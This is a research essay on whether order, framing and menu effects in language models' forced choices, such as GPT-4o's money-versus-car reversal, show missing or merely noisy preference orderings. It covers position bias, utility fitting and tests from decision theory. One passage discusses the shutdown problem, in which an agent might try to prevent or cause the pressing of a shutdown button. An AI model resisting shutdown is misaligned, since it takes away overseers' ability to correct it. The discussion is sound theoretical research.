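# Framing, order and menu effects as evidence against context-free preferences in learned policies

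## What it means for a policy to have context-free preferences

Researchers study the preferences of language models by putting two outcomes in a prompt, recording which one the model chooses, and repeating this over many pairs to build a ranking. The method runs into difficulty when a model's choice between the same two outcomes changes. In *Utility Engineering*, for example, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". It answered "A" whether option A was the money or the car, so its choice changed when the labels were swapped.

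This is an order effect, a change in choice caused by listing the same options in a different order. Newer models show it too. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models about every pair of 32 qualities that a future update might improve in a model, such as honesty or pride, with each pair shown in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 18.8% of decisive pairs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and in 46.2% for Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5.

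A policy is a trained system's rule for turning an input into a probability for each possible output or action. For a language model, the input is the text so far and the output is the next piece of text. An outcome is what a choice would bring about, such as receiving the car. The menu is the set of options offered in one choice. A frame is any feature of how the choice is presented that leaves the outcomes unchanged, such as the listing order, the letters that label the options, the wording, or unrelated text around the question. A context-free preference is a preference between two outcomes that stays the same regardless of the wording, the listing order, the surrounding task or the other options. GPT-4o's answers about the car and the money do not appear to express a context-free preference.

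### Complete and transitive orderings

An ordering is a ranking of outcomes by preference. It is complete if, for any two outcomes A and B, one ranks above the other or the two tie. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C, which rules out preference cycles.

Three outcomes are enough to violate either property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a stamp collector whose preferences form a cycle. If the collector prefers a red stamp to a green one, green to blue, and blue to red, a dealer can charge 10 cents each time to swap the collector's red stamp for a blue one, the blue for a green, and the green for the original red. The collector accepts each trade and ends up with the same stamp, 30 cents poorer. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and it is the best-known argument that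 a rational agent's preferences should be transitive.

Preferences can be transitive but incomplete. Suppose the collector prefers red to green but has no view about how blue compares with either, not even that they are equally good. Two of the three pairs then have no ranking, but the preferences contain no cycle.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Someone who prefers neither of two options may consider them equal in value, or may consider them incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Much of the argument about language models depends on this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to the legal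 career would make it the better choice, yet a slightly higher salary for the lawyer does not seem to settle the matter. If the choice were between two identical posts at the same law firm, a small rise in pay at either would settle it.

The person is indifferent between the two identical posts, so any small improvement to one would make them prefer it. They have a preferential gap between law and music because they have no ranking of the two, and a small improvement to either wouldn't create one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines both terms using weak preference, meaning "at least as good as". An agent is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other, and has a preferential gap if it weakly prefers neither. Completeness is the condition that there are no preferential gaps.

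We cannot tell these cases apart from one choice. A person who becomes a lawyer may strictly prefer law, but they may also have flipped a coin to break a tie or picked arbitrarily to fill a gap. Repeating the same choice does not help much, because ties and gaps both allow any mixture of picks. We can separate the cases by offering a further choice in which one option is slightly better than before. Tests that distinguish these cases in language models build on this idea.

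Some philosophers deny that the careers show a gap. One reply is that the careers stand in a definite relation, but the person does not know enough to see it. Another is that "at least as good as" is vague, like "bald", so for each career the claim that it is better may be indeterminate rather than false. Preferences raise similar doubts. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes incompleteness that reflection could resolve in exactly one way, because a complete ranking lies behind it, from incompleteness that nothing could resolve. A policy whose answers look incomplete might have either kind.

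### How to read a choice off a language model

Most of the experiments use forced choice, in which the model must name one of the listed options. The standard prompt that Mazeika and colleagues used describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer, and allows only the option's letter as a reply. The model cannot answer "neither" or "I have no view", so it gives a single letter whether it firmly prefers one state, is indifferent between them, or has no ranking of them.

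Behind the letter there is a probability. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each one it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. For the two answer letters it gives

log-odds of "A" over "B" = ln( P("A") / P("B") ) = ( score of "A" − score of "B" ) / T

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Zero means an even chance, and a positive number favours "A". T is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If the score for "A" is 0.4 higher and the model considers only these two letters, it will answer "A" about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 69% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "A" approaches 1. Experimenters who cannot see the probabilities estimate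 them by asking the same question repeatedly; Mazeika and colleagues put most of their prompts to each model ten times at a temperature of 1. Repeated sampling is also the practical method for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of each letter then depends on the reasoning sampled before it.

If a model answers "A" six times and "B" four times to the same prompt, the variation comes from random sampling, and a lower temperature will reduce it. An order effect is a difference between prompts, in which the probabilities change when the options swap places. Temperature cannot remove this effect because it scales the log-odds without changing their sign. A model that is more likely to answer "A" in both orders will therefore remain so at any temperature.

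The order of two options can reverse which one a model favours. Suppose a model's log-odds favour the money over the car by 0.4 because of the options themselves, and favour whichever option comes first by 1.0. With the money first, the log-odds of "A" are 1.4, a probability of about 80%. With the car first, they are 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, or about 65%. The model favours "A" both times, so its more likely choice switches from the money to the car. If the money's advantage were 3.0 instead, the log-odds would be 4.0 and −2.0, and the model would favour the money in either position. Position therefore matters most when the options are close, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that pattern in models' choices between pairs of options. Counterbalancing means asking each question in both orders and combining the answers so that position cancels out. Here it recovers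 the 0.4, but it would produce a number for any policy, including one that doesn't rank cars against money at all.

Yazan's flip rates need careful interpretation for the same reason. Each model saw each pair only once in each order per version of the question, so any single flip could be sampling noise. But noise alone would split the flips evenly between the two positions. Yazan also reports a position score, which is 0 if position makes no difference and 1 if the model always picks the option in the same position. Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 0.45 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.07. Most of Claude-Sonnet-5's flips therefore look like a response to the order of the options, while noise could explain a fair part of GPT-5.6-Terra's.

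An agent that always takes the first product on a list will split its choices evenly between two products when the results are pooled over both orders. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, therefore warns against treating an even split in pooled results as indifference. In the audit, the agent took the first product on the list in 56.3% of 14,976 trials.

### Choice as a function of menu and frame

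Economists faced the same problem with people, who may vote for a candidate because the name stands at the top of the ballot. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, proposed a notation for it. Classical theory describes a chooser by a function that takes a menu and returns the chosen option. They added the frame as a second input and wrote c(A, f) for the option that the chooser takes from menu A under frame f. (A is the whole menu here, and has nothing to do with the answer letter.) GPT-4o's reversal then reads:

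c({money, car}, money first) = money

c({money, car}, car first) = car

The notation is useful only if f really is a frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn against including in the frame any information that a rational chooser would take into account, because such information changes what the options are. In their example, a matchmaker selects a husband from a set of men. The bride's identity is not a frame, because a different bride makes for a different marriage. The warning applies to Yazan's experiment, which also varied whether the model or another AI assistant would receive the update. This change produced 16 of the 26 statistically significant shifts found across all the variations. But an improvement to another assistant is a different outcome, so a policy can rank it differently without being inconsistent. Asking which quality "the developers" should choose, instead of "you", is closer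 to a pure change of frame, and it produced only three of the shifts.

Choice is context-free if it meets two conditions. First, the frame makes no difference, so c(A, f) = c(A, g) for every menu A and every pair of frames f and g. Second, the ranking of any two outcomes stays the same from one menu to another. A traveller who chooses the train over the bus, but chooses the bus when a taxi is also available, violates the second condition. This is a menu effect, because adding the taxi reverses the ranking of the train and the bus though neither has changed. For a policy that answers with probabilities, c(A, f) can stand for the most probable option.

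These are conditions on choices, which can depend on the frame even when preferences do not. For example, an agent that is indifferent between two outcomes, or has a preferential gap between them, might take whichever comes first when forced to choose. Context-freedom and completeness are also separate properties. A policy could have the same gap in every context, or it could have a complete ranking under each frame that changes from one frame to the next.

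An observer who ignores the frames may be unable to tell which of these it is. Salant and Rubinstein consider a chooser for whom each frame triggers its own complete ranking, and an observer who records only which options the chooser takes from each menu under at least one frame. They assume a mild condition, that an option which wins in two menus, each under some frame, also wins under some frame when the menus are merged. They prove that the record is then identical to that of a chooser with one fixed, possibly incomplete ordering, in which one outcome ranks above another only if it wins between the two under every frame. Under a stronger condition the record fits a complete ordering with ties, but the ties may not be real. In one of their examples, a shopper takes the first item on a list that is good enough. Over all possible lists the shopper seems indifferent between the satisfactory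 items, despite valuing some of them above others. Pooling answers over both orders loses information in much the same way, which is a reason to keep the results for each order separate.

A simpler approach is to build stability into the definition of preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count someone as preferring one option to another only if the attraction lasts over a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in the context. Completeness then means that choices do not change when irrelevant features of the context do. They allow that a complete ordering could still model someone whose answers fluctuate at random, but they think systematic changes with presentation, which psychologists have documented at length in people, count against such a model. By this standard, GPT-4o's reversal is a failure of completeness if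 it is systematic. The definition is reasonable for their purpose, which is to decide how to model people's choices. It is less helpful for finding out what a policy has learned, because it does not distinguish a policy that has no ranking of the two outcomes from one that has a ranking but expresses it badly.

That difference matters for AI safety. Thornley's shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems on why this is hard. All three assume that preferences do not vary with the menu, and the Second and Third also assume that preferences are complete. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much the First Theorem shows about catastrophic risk, but does not challenge its assumptions about menus and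 transitivity. If trained policies have preferential gaps, the theorems that need completeness do not apply to them as stated, and Thornley has explored training agents to have such gaps so that they stay shutdownable. If the policies instead have complete orderings that forced choices distort, their reversals do not exempt them from those theorems.

A reversal like GPT-4o's could mean that a policy has no preference ordering, or that it has one and expresses it imperfectly. Training may have left GPT-4o with no ranking of $3,000 against a car, in which case the listing order determined its answers. Or it may have learned a ranking, perhaps a tie or something close to one, and the position of the options then distorted its one-letter answers.

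## How to tell a noisy ordering from a missing one

There are several ways to distort an ordering and several ways to lack one. Take a policy that reverses its choice between money and a car. At least five explanations are possible:

- Random error: the policy has one complete ordering, and chance disturbs each answer.
- Fixed bias: the policy has one complete ordering, and the presentation adds a constant bonus to one option, for example whichever comes first.
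- Gaps: the policy ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. Where it has no ranking, something in the context settles the answer, such as the listing order or a stray word.
- Separate orderings: the policy has a complete ordering in each context, but the orderings disagree. It might rank the car above the money in a conversation about commuting and below it in one about debt.
- No ordering: even in a single context, the choices fit no ranking, complete or partial.

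If random error or fixed bias explains the inconsistent answers, the policy still has a complete ordering. The other three explanations imply that no single complete ordering holds in every context. The explanations can combine, and any policy that samples its answers probably has some random error, but each explanation on its own predicts different results.

| | Repeat the same prompt | Swap the two options | Slightly improve one of a close pair | Look for cycles in one context | Compare contexts |
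|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary | No further change | Its probability rises | Only by chance | Same ranking |
| Fixed bias | Same answer | Reversals between close values | Its probability rises | None | Same ranking once the bias is removed |
| Gaps | Same or mixed answers | Reversals in unranked pairs | No change | Possible through unranked pairs | Only unranked pairs change |
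| Separate orderings | Same answer | Reversals if order selects the ordering | Its probability rises | None | Different rankings |
| No ordering | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Common | No ranking to compare |

### How a position bonus produces reversals

Suppose a policy's preference for x over y adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing x, and being listed first adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing an option. With x first, the log-odds of choosing x are 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the policy chooses x 92% of the time. With x second, they are 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it chooses x 18% of the time. The policy usually picks y when y comes first, even though it ranks x above y in both orders.

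Averaging the two log-odds gives (2.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.5, the true difference in value. Half the distance between them gives the bonus, 2. With a value gap of 3, the policy would favour x in either position, choosing it 99% of the time when first and 73% when second. In general, for a value gap v and a bonus b,

log-odds of x when first = v + b

log-odds of x when second = v − b

If v is the difference in value between two outcomes and b is the bonus from a fixed bias, v + b and v − b have opposite signs only if v lies between −b and b. The bias therefore reverses choices only where the difference in value is smaller than the bonus. Preferential gaps need not follow this pattern, since they could appear wherever two outcomes are hard to compare.

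The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength and sets the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal to the difference in their strengths. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge other models' answers, traces the idea of an added order-effect term to Davidson and Beaver (1977). *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends such a term for any ranking built from pairwise judgments.

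A strong position bias can make a firm ranking look like near-indifference if one averages probabilities instead of log-odds. In the first example, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.21. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that, for options of nearly equal quality, this averaging multiplies the log-odds by 1 − D², where D is the advantage in probability that position alone gives. Here D is 0.76, so the factor is about 0.42. Leaving position out of a fitted model has a similar effect. In *OSCAR*'s calculations, as the position effect grows from 0 to 4, a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality falls from 1 to 0.08 if the model omits position, but stays at 1 if the model includes it.

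The strength of position bias varies greatly between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a position term for three models comparing texts, where a negative value indicates a bias towards the second option. The term was about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5.

### Repeating the question and swapping the options

Asking the identical question repeatedly shows how often the winner changes by chance. If random error fully explains the reversals, swapping the options should change the winner no more often than repeating the question.

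*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) ran both checks on a model called JEV, using pairwise comparisons from political science studies. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner about 1.4% of the time, while swapping the order changed it 8.8% of the time in one study and 8.5% in another. Random error can't account for most of the changes caused by swapping. Even so, the scores computed from the two orders correlated at 0.982, so the overall ranking hardly depended on the order.

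The bias may not be fixed. In the same results, JEV leaned towards the second option in one study and had almost no average lean in the other, although the flip rates were nearly equal. The paper suggests that the effect depends on the question. Averaging over both orders still removes a position bonus that varies between questions, as long as the bonus for each question stays the same size when the options swap places.

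However, counterbalancing cannot distinguish an order bias from a missing preference. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge research ideas, reports order-sensitive pairs separately. It treats a reversal as a sign that the judge cannot resolve the comparison, which averaging would hide. Reporting the pairs separately is sensible, but the interpretation is too strong, because the policy in the worked example reverses its choice even though it values x half a unit more.

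### Improving one option slightly

The small-improvement test is meant to distinguish a tie from a gap in an ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

To test a policy, we find two outcomes, x and y, between which it shows no overall preference, and add a small benefit to y to make y+. We check that the policy prefers y+ to y, then offer it a choice between x and y+. If x and y were tied, the policy should now favour y+, but if it has no ordering between them, it may still show no preference.

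Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) formalize this reasoning in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*. They count a person as indifferent between two options only if both options compare in the same way with every other option. In one example, a person chooses x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always chooses y over z. If the person were indifferent in both of the even splits, they would also have to be indifferent between y and z. They conclude that the person is more plausibly indecisive about x.

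Ok and Tserenjigmid's formal test depends only on whether each option has any chance of being chosen, which makes it a poor fit for language models. A model sampled at a temperature of 1 gives every answer letter some probability, and they point out that any such chooser trivially passes the test for indifference. We need to look at the size of the probabilities instead. Suppose the policy chooses y+ over y 73% of the time, a difference of 1 in log-odds. If x and y are tied on the same scale, it should also choose y+ over x 73% of the time. If the policy has no ranking between x and y, that figure could stay at 50%.

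By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 50% to 73% takes about 65 answers to each version of the question, and detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes nearly 1,600. Finding no change after a handful of samples is therefore very weak evidence that there was none. Even without a gap, the rise may be smaller than 1 in log-odds, because y+ against y is an easy comparison between two versions of the same thing. The evidence for a gap is strongest when a clear improvement has no effect.

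Position bias can make a complete ordering look incomplete here. In the earlier policy, with a value difference of 0.5 and a bonus of 2 for the first option, improving y by 0.3 leaves the first option the likelier choice in both orders. The same would happen if the policy had no ranking and used position to decide. Option x wins in both orders only if it is worth at least 2 more than y. Wins that hold in both orders form what Ok and Tserenjigmid call a Luce threshold preorder, in which one option ranks above another only if its value is higher by more than a set amount. This ordering is usually incomplete, although the values behind it are complete.

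The choice probabilities can still distinguish a noisy ordering from a missing one. If the policy has an ordering and a fixed position bias, the improvement to the other option lowers the chance of choosing x from 92% to 90% when x is first, and from 18% to 14% when x is second. If the policy doesn't rank the two options and position decides the choice, neither probability has to change. Recording only the winning letter discards this evidence.

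*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects that the small-improvement argument assumes transitivity. Someone who assumed completeness instead could use the same choices to argue that transitivity fails. A failed small-improvement test therefore counts against an ordering that is both complete and transitive, but it doesn't show which property to give up.

### Cycles and changes of context

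We can test transitivity directly by asking a policy to choose between every pair in a set of three outcomes while holding the context fixed. A cycle in single answers proves little, since a policy that settled each pair by a coin flip would produce one in a quarter of such sets, and random error can produce one among nearly equal options. A better test is whether the choice probabilities form a cycle. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a policy chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it chooses x over z at least half the time. A policy with fixed values and independent errors of the same kind on every option always satisfies this condition.

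Forced choices can also form a cycle when the underlying preferences do not. A policy might prefer y+ to y but have no ranking of x against either, and still pick y over x and x over y+ when forced to choose. A cycle is much better evidence that the policy has no ordering if each of the three choices holds in both listing orders and under several wordings, because it is then harder to argue that the context decided any choice between unranked options.

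Comparing whole rankings between contexts helps to distinguish gaps in one ordering from a separate ordering for each context. If the policy has gaps, the pairs it does rank should keep their order in every context, and only the unranked pairs should change. If it has separate orderings, even strong preferences may reverse between contexts, while the choices within each context remain transitive.

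This explanation can be tested only if the number of orderings is limited. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, prove that N − 1 orderings are enough to explain any pattern of choices from menus drawn from N options, and that as N grows, almost every pattern needs that many. An explanation that adds a new ordering for each prompt would therefore fit any pattern of choices. Allowing only one ordering for each of two personas rules out most patterns, so that hypothesis can be tested.

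Researchers also need to keep contexts separate when they run the tests, because pooling a policy's answers across contexts could create a reversal that occurs in none of them. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example with two choosers. One chooses x over y 20% of the time and, when z is also available, chooses x 30% of the time and y 60%, so it favors y in both cases. The other chooses x over y 70% of the time and, with z available, chooses x 80% of the time and y 5%, so it favors x in both cases. If we pool their choices equally, y wins the two-way choice with 55%, but x wins the three-way choice with 55%, even though neither chooser reversed.

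### What adding an option can rule out

In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random error, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) contrasts this with models in which the whole utility function is random, so the chooser may rank the options differently each time. Choices that fit this broader kind of random utility model do not show that the chooser has a single underlying ranking.

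The most common version is the logit or Luce model, in which the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like distribution. The probability of choosing x is then proportional to e raised to the value of x. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the odds between two options do not change when a third is added:

P(x) / P(y) = e^(value of x − value of y)

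A language model can violate the condition even though the formula that turns its scores into probabilities has the same form. Adding an option changes the prompt, which can change all the scores.

A failure of independence rules out the logit model but not other kinds of random error. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, and the commuter now takes the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the train over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1. A fixed set of values can explain this if the errors for the two buses are correlated, for example because the commuter dislikes all buses on some days.

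Regularity is a weaker condition, which requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Every random utility model satisfies it. If x has the highest total among x, y and z, it also has the highest total between x and y, so removing z cannot make x less likely to be chosen. As *A Random Attention Model* (2017) notes, no random utility model can therefore produce a violation. A violation rules out random error alone, even if the errors are correlated, and it rules out a policy that selects at random among separate orderings without regard to the menu. It does not rule out gaps in the ordering that the new option helps to fill, an ordering that changes with the menu, or the lack of any ordering.

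A policy could also have one complete ordering and still produce a violation if it overlooks options. Suppose a chooser ranks y above x and always notices both when they are the only options. If adding z makes the chooser overlook y half the time, the probability of choosing x can rise from zero to as much as a half. *A Random Attention Model* allows for such cases. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, get a similar result from limited attention to attributes such as a car's performance or safety. In one of their models, the ranking on each attribute stays fixed, but adding a decoy (an option clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other) can reverse the choice between the originals.

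Position bias can produce a violation too. In the worked example, the policy chooses x 18% of the time when y comes first. If we put a worthless third option ahead of both, that option takes the position bonus without winning, and the probability of x rises to 62%. Even averaged over every order, the share of x rises from 55% to 58%. An experimenter who suspects a bonus for first place should also test the new option at the end of the list, where it doesn't change which option gets the bonus. Without this control, a violation in an experiment that adds a third option to a language model's menu can't count as evidence against a fixed bias.

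A fixed bias also has testable limits. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) study choosers who value an option more when it has a mark such as a "best-seller" label. The menu stays the same and only the labels change. In their example, 70% of people choose product a when nothing has a label, 45% when either b or c has one, and 10% when both do.

No mix of people who each give a fixed bonus to each labelled option could produce this pattern, even if their values and bonuses differ. Labelling only b draws 25% of people away from a, and so does labelling only c. Anyone who leaves a when both are labelled must prefer labelled b or labelled c to a, so they would also have left when only that product was labelled. At most 50% can therefore leave when both are labelled, and at least 20% should still choose a, but only 10% do.

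Cheung and Masatlioglu also consider a logit version in which a label multiplies an option's weight by a constant, which is the same as adding a constant to its log-odds. In the worked example, a bonus of 2 multiplies the first option's weight by about 7.4.

### Why a fitted scale cannot establish completeness

Many studies summarise a model's choices by fitting a utility scale, which assigns a number to each outcome. Because numbers are ordered, the scale ranks or ties every pair of outcomes and is transitive, whatever choices the policy made.

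The basic Bradley–Terry model can rank options strictly even when a policy shows no preference between some of them. In a version of Ok and Tserenjigmid's example, a policy chooses between x and y at random, and between x and z at random, but chooses y over z 90% of the time. With equal data on each pair, the best fit puts y highest, x in the middle and z lowest. It predicts that the policy will choose y over x 64% of the time and y over z 76% of the time.

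The prediction errors contain evidence, since the predicted 64% is well above the observed 50%. But the test depends on which pairs are in the data. Without z, a tie would fit the even split between x and y perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's order effects as indifference partly because treating them as even splits improves the fit to its other choices. A good fit shows that a tie is a useful summary, but a gap in the ordering could produce the same even split.

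Even a perfect fit to the standard random utility model, which adds errors to fixed values, would not show whether an ordering is noisy or missing. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that the model can also represent someone with an incomplete preference who picks at random among options that nothing clearly beats.

Forced choice adds to the problem by requiring an answer for every pair. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that economists have often defended completeness on the ground that people do eventually make choices, which assumes that a choice expresses a ranking. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, people who could postpone a choice at a small cost generally made more consistent active choices than people who had to pick. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice did.

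In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". Between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in concrete dilemmas, many models made too few definite choices to support a stable ranking. This is good evidence that forced choice can create the appearance of a complete ranking. It is weaker evidence of gaps in the models' preferences, because "Depends" may reflect caution learned in training or a reasonable request for more detail.

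### When the menu carries information

Some menu effects are rational. In an example from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, which Kalai and colleagues retell, a diner chooses chicken over steak when those are the only dishes, but chooses steak when frog's legs are also available. A restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a skilled cook, so the diner now expects a better steak.

Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, extend the story to a full cycle. A visitor to a strange city chooses salmon over steak on the first night, frog's legs over salmon on the second, and steak over frog's legs on the third. The visitor's actual ranking is transitive, running from good steak to frog's legs to salmon to bad steak. The visitor treats steak on the first and third menus as different outcomes because only the third menu suggests a good kitchen. Kirchsteiger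 and Puppe prove that, under any sensible rule that always names a single choice, even tiny differences in what menus suggest can produce cycles for some beliefs.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes from such problems that we cannot decide whether a set of choices is consistent by looking at the choices alone. We also need to know something external, such as the chooser's goals, values or norms. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake violates independence if we describe the slices only by size, but the guest may want to avoid looking greedy.

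This objection can go too far, since an observer who may redescribe the options after every reversal can make any behaviour look rational. Experimenters can limit it by stating what a menu might otherwise suggest. If the diner already knows that the steak is excellent, seeing frog's legs on the menu should no longer affect the choice. "A car" is also ambiguous, since it may suggest an old hatchback next to $3,000 and something much grander next to a yacht. Specifying the make, age and price would remove most of that ambiguity. Order effects are harder to explain this way, because swapping the car and the $3,000 tells the model almost nothing new about either.

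## A car or $3,000, listed in both orders

GPT-4o's answers about the car come from an appendix to a much larger experiment. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They concluded that larger models have coherent preferences that a single utility scale describes well. When a model chose between two outcomes by their position, they counted its answers as a tie.

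### How Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities

They put each pair to a model in both orders, usually ten times per order, and pooled the answers. If a model chose the kayak over a horse in 14 of 20 answers, the data recorded a 70% preference for the kayak. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which is a random utility model with normally distributed errors. Each outcome o has a mean utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and the errors are independent, so

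P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability, which is 50% for a difference of 0 and about 84% for a difference of 1. If the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and the horse 0.4, both with a variance of 0.5, the predicted preference for the kayak is Φ(0.6), or about 73%. The fitting procedure searches for the means and variances whose predictions come closest to the recorded preferences.

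The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the procedure starts with a random selection in which every outcome appears equally often. After each fit, it adds pairs, favouring those whose utilities look close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. Close pairs are the most informative about a ranking, but position also influences them the most, so the treatment of order effects matters a good deal.

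Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, gave more one-sided answers, and that the fitted utilities predicted these models' choices on held-out pairs more accurately. Cycles were also rarer in these models, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels.

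Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend in 20 models that had to carry out the task they chose. In one experiment the models picked which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora, and more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). But some of the models had a strong position bias, which can produce cycles by itself. When Wang and colleagues excluded models whose bias toward one position was about 1.15 or more in log-odds, the correlation among the remaining 14 was −0.60. In a second experiment, with workplace tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

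Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That preference is reasonable if the worry is that someone could exploit the cycles. The unfiltered results are less helpful for finding out whether a policy has a preference ordering, since some of the apparent growth in coherence could be a decline in position bias.

### The case for reading "always A" as indifference

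In Appendix G of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o three different sums of money against a car:

| Money offered | Answer with money as A | Answer with car as A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) |
| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) |

GPT-4o's choices at $1,000 and $10,000 are sensible and do not depend on the order. Mazeika and colleagues infer that it weighs money against cars, and that "always pick A" is a strategy it has learned for expressing indifference when the prompt allows no neutral answer. They found the same pattern in other pairs on which GPT-4o had no firm preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B" instead.

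Their main statistical evidence comes from fitting utilities in two ways. Across a wide range of models, the fit predicted held-out choices markedly better when they averaged the answers over both orders. Averaging turns "always A" into an even split, which the utility model treats as a tie or close to one. They call the improvement strong evidence that order effects are a way of indicating neutrality.

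The results at $1,000 and $10,000 count against the idea that GPT-4o has no ordering of money and cars. The shared letter is weaker evidence, because a constant bonus for "A" would also push every close choice in the same direction. Models show such biases even when they have no preference to express. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reviews earlier work on multiple-choice tests, in which researchers traced a bias towards particular option letters to the letter tokens themselves. Other researchers found that position matters when a model is uncertain between its top answers, though being uncertain which answer is correct is different from being indifferent between them.

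The improvement in fit also does not show whether a model is indifferent between a pair of outcomes, has a small preference that position bias outweighs, or has no ranking of them. If the model always answers "A" for the pair, then without averaging the recorded winner is whichever outcome the experimenter listed first, which no utility scale can predict. Averaging removes this noise in all three cases. A more informative test would compare averaging with a statistical model that has a separate term for position, like the one Wang and colleagues fitted.

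The indifference reading is also a problem for the paper's main argument, which uses one-sided answers as a proxy for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues define complete preferences in a way that allows ties. If smaller models answer by position because they are indifferent, their even splits are not evidence that their preferences are less complete than those of larger models.

### Indifference can hold at only one price

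Suppose GPT-4o always prefers more money to less and is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000. It should then prefer $3,100 to the car, and the car to $2,900. Exact indifference can therefore explain position-based answers at only one price.

With only three prices tested, $3,000 might happen to be the price at which GPT-4o values the money and the car equally, though that would be quite a coincidence. If GPT-4o also answers by position at $2,500 and $3,500, the bias towards "A" might be larger than the difference in value throughout that range. Alternatively, there might be a preferential gap between the money and the car, so that adding a little money does not settle the choice.

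We could test whether GPT-4o is indifferent across the whole band because differences of a few hundred dollars are too small to matter by offering it $2,500 against $3,500 directly. If it takes the larger sum in both orders, the two sums cannot both tie with the car unless ties are intransitive. We could still call GPT-4o indifferent if we allowed intransitive ties, but we would have to give up the utility scale, which assigns the car one number and so allows it to tie with only one of the two sums.

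If a person chooses a over b and soon afterwards b over a, we can always call the two a tie, and we can even treat a cycle as a tie among three options. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak, who ran an early experiment on inconsistent choice, warned in 1959 that this approach "would probably make indifference all-pervasive" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024, *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*). It would also make the claim that someone has coherent preferences almost impossible to refute, since every apparent counterexample would be counted as a tie.

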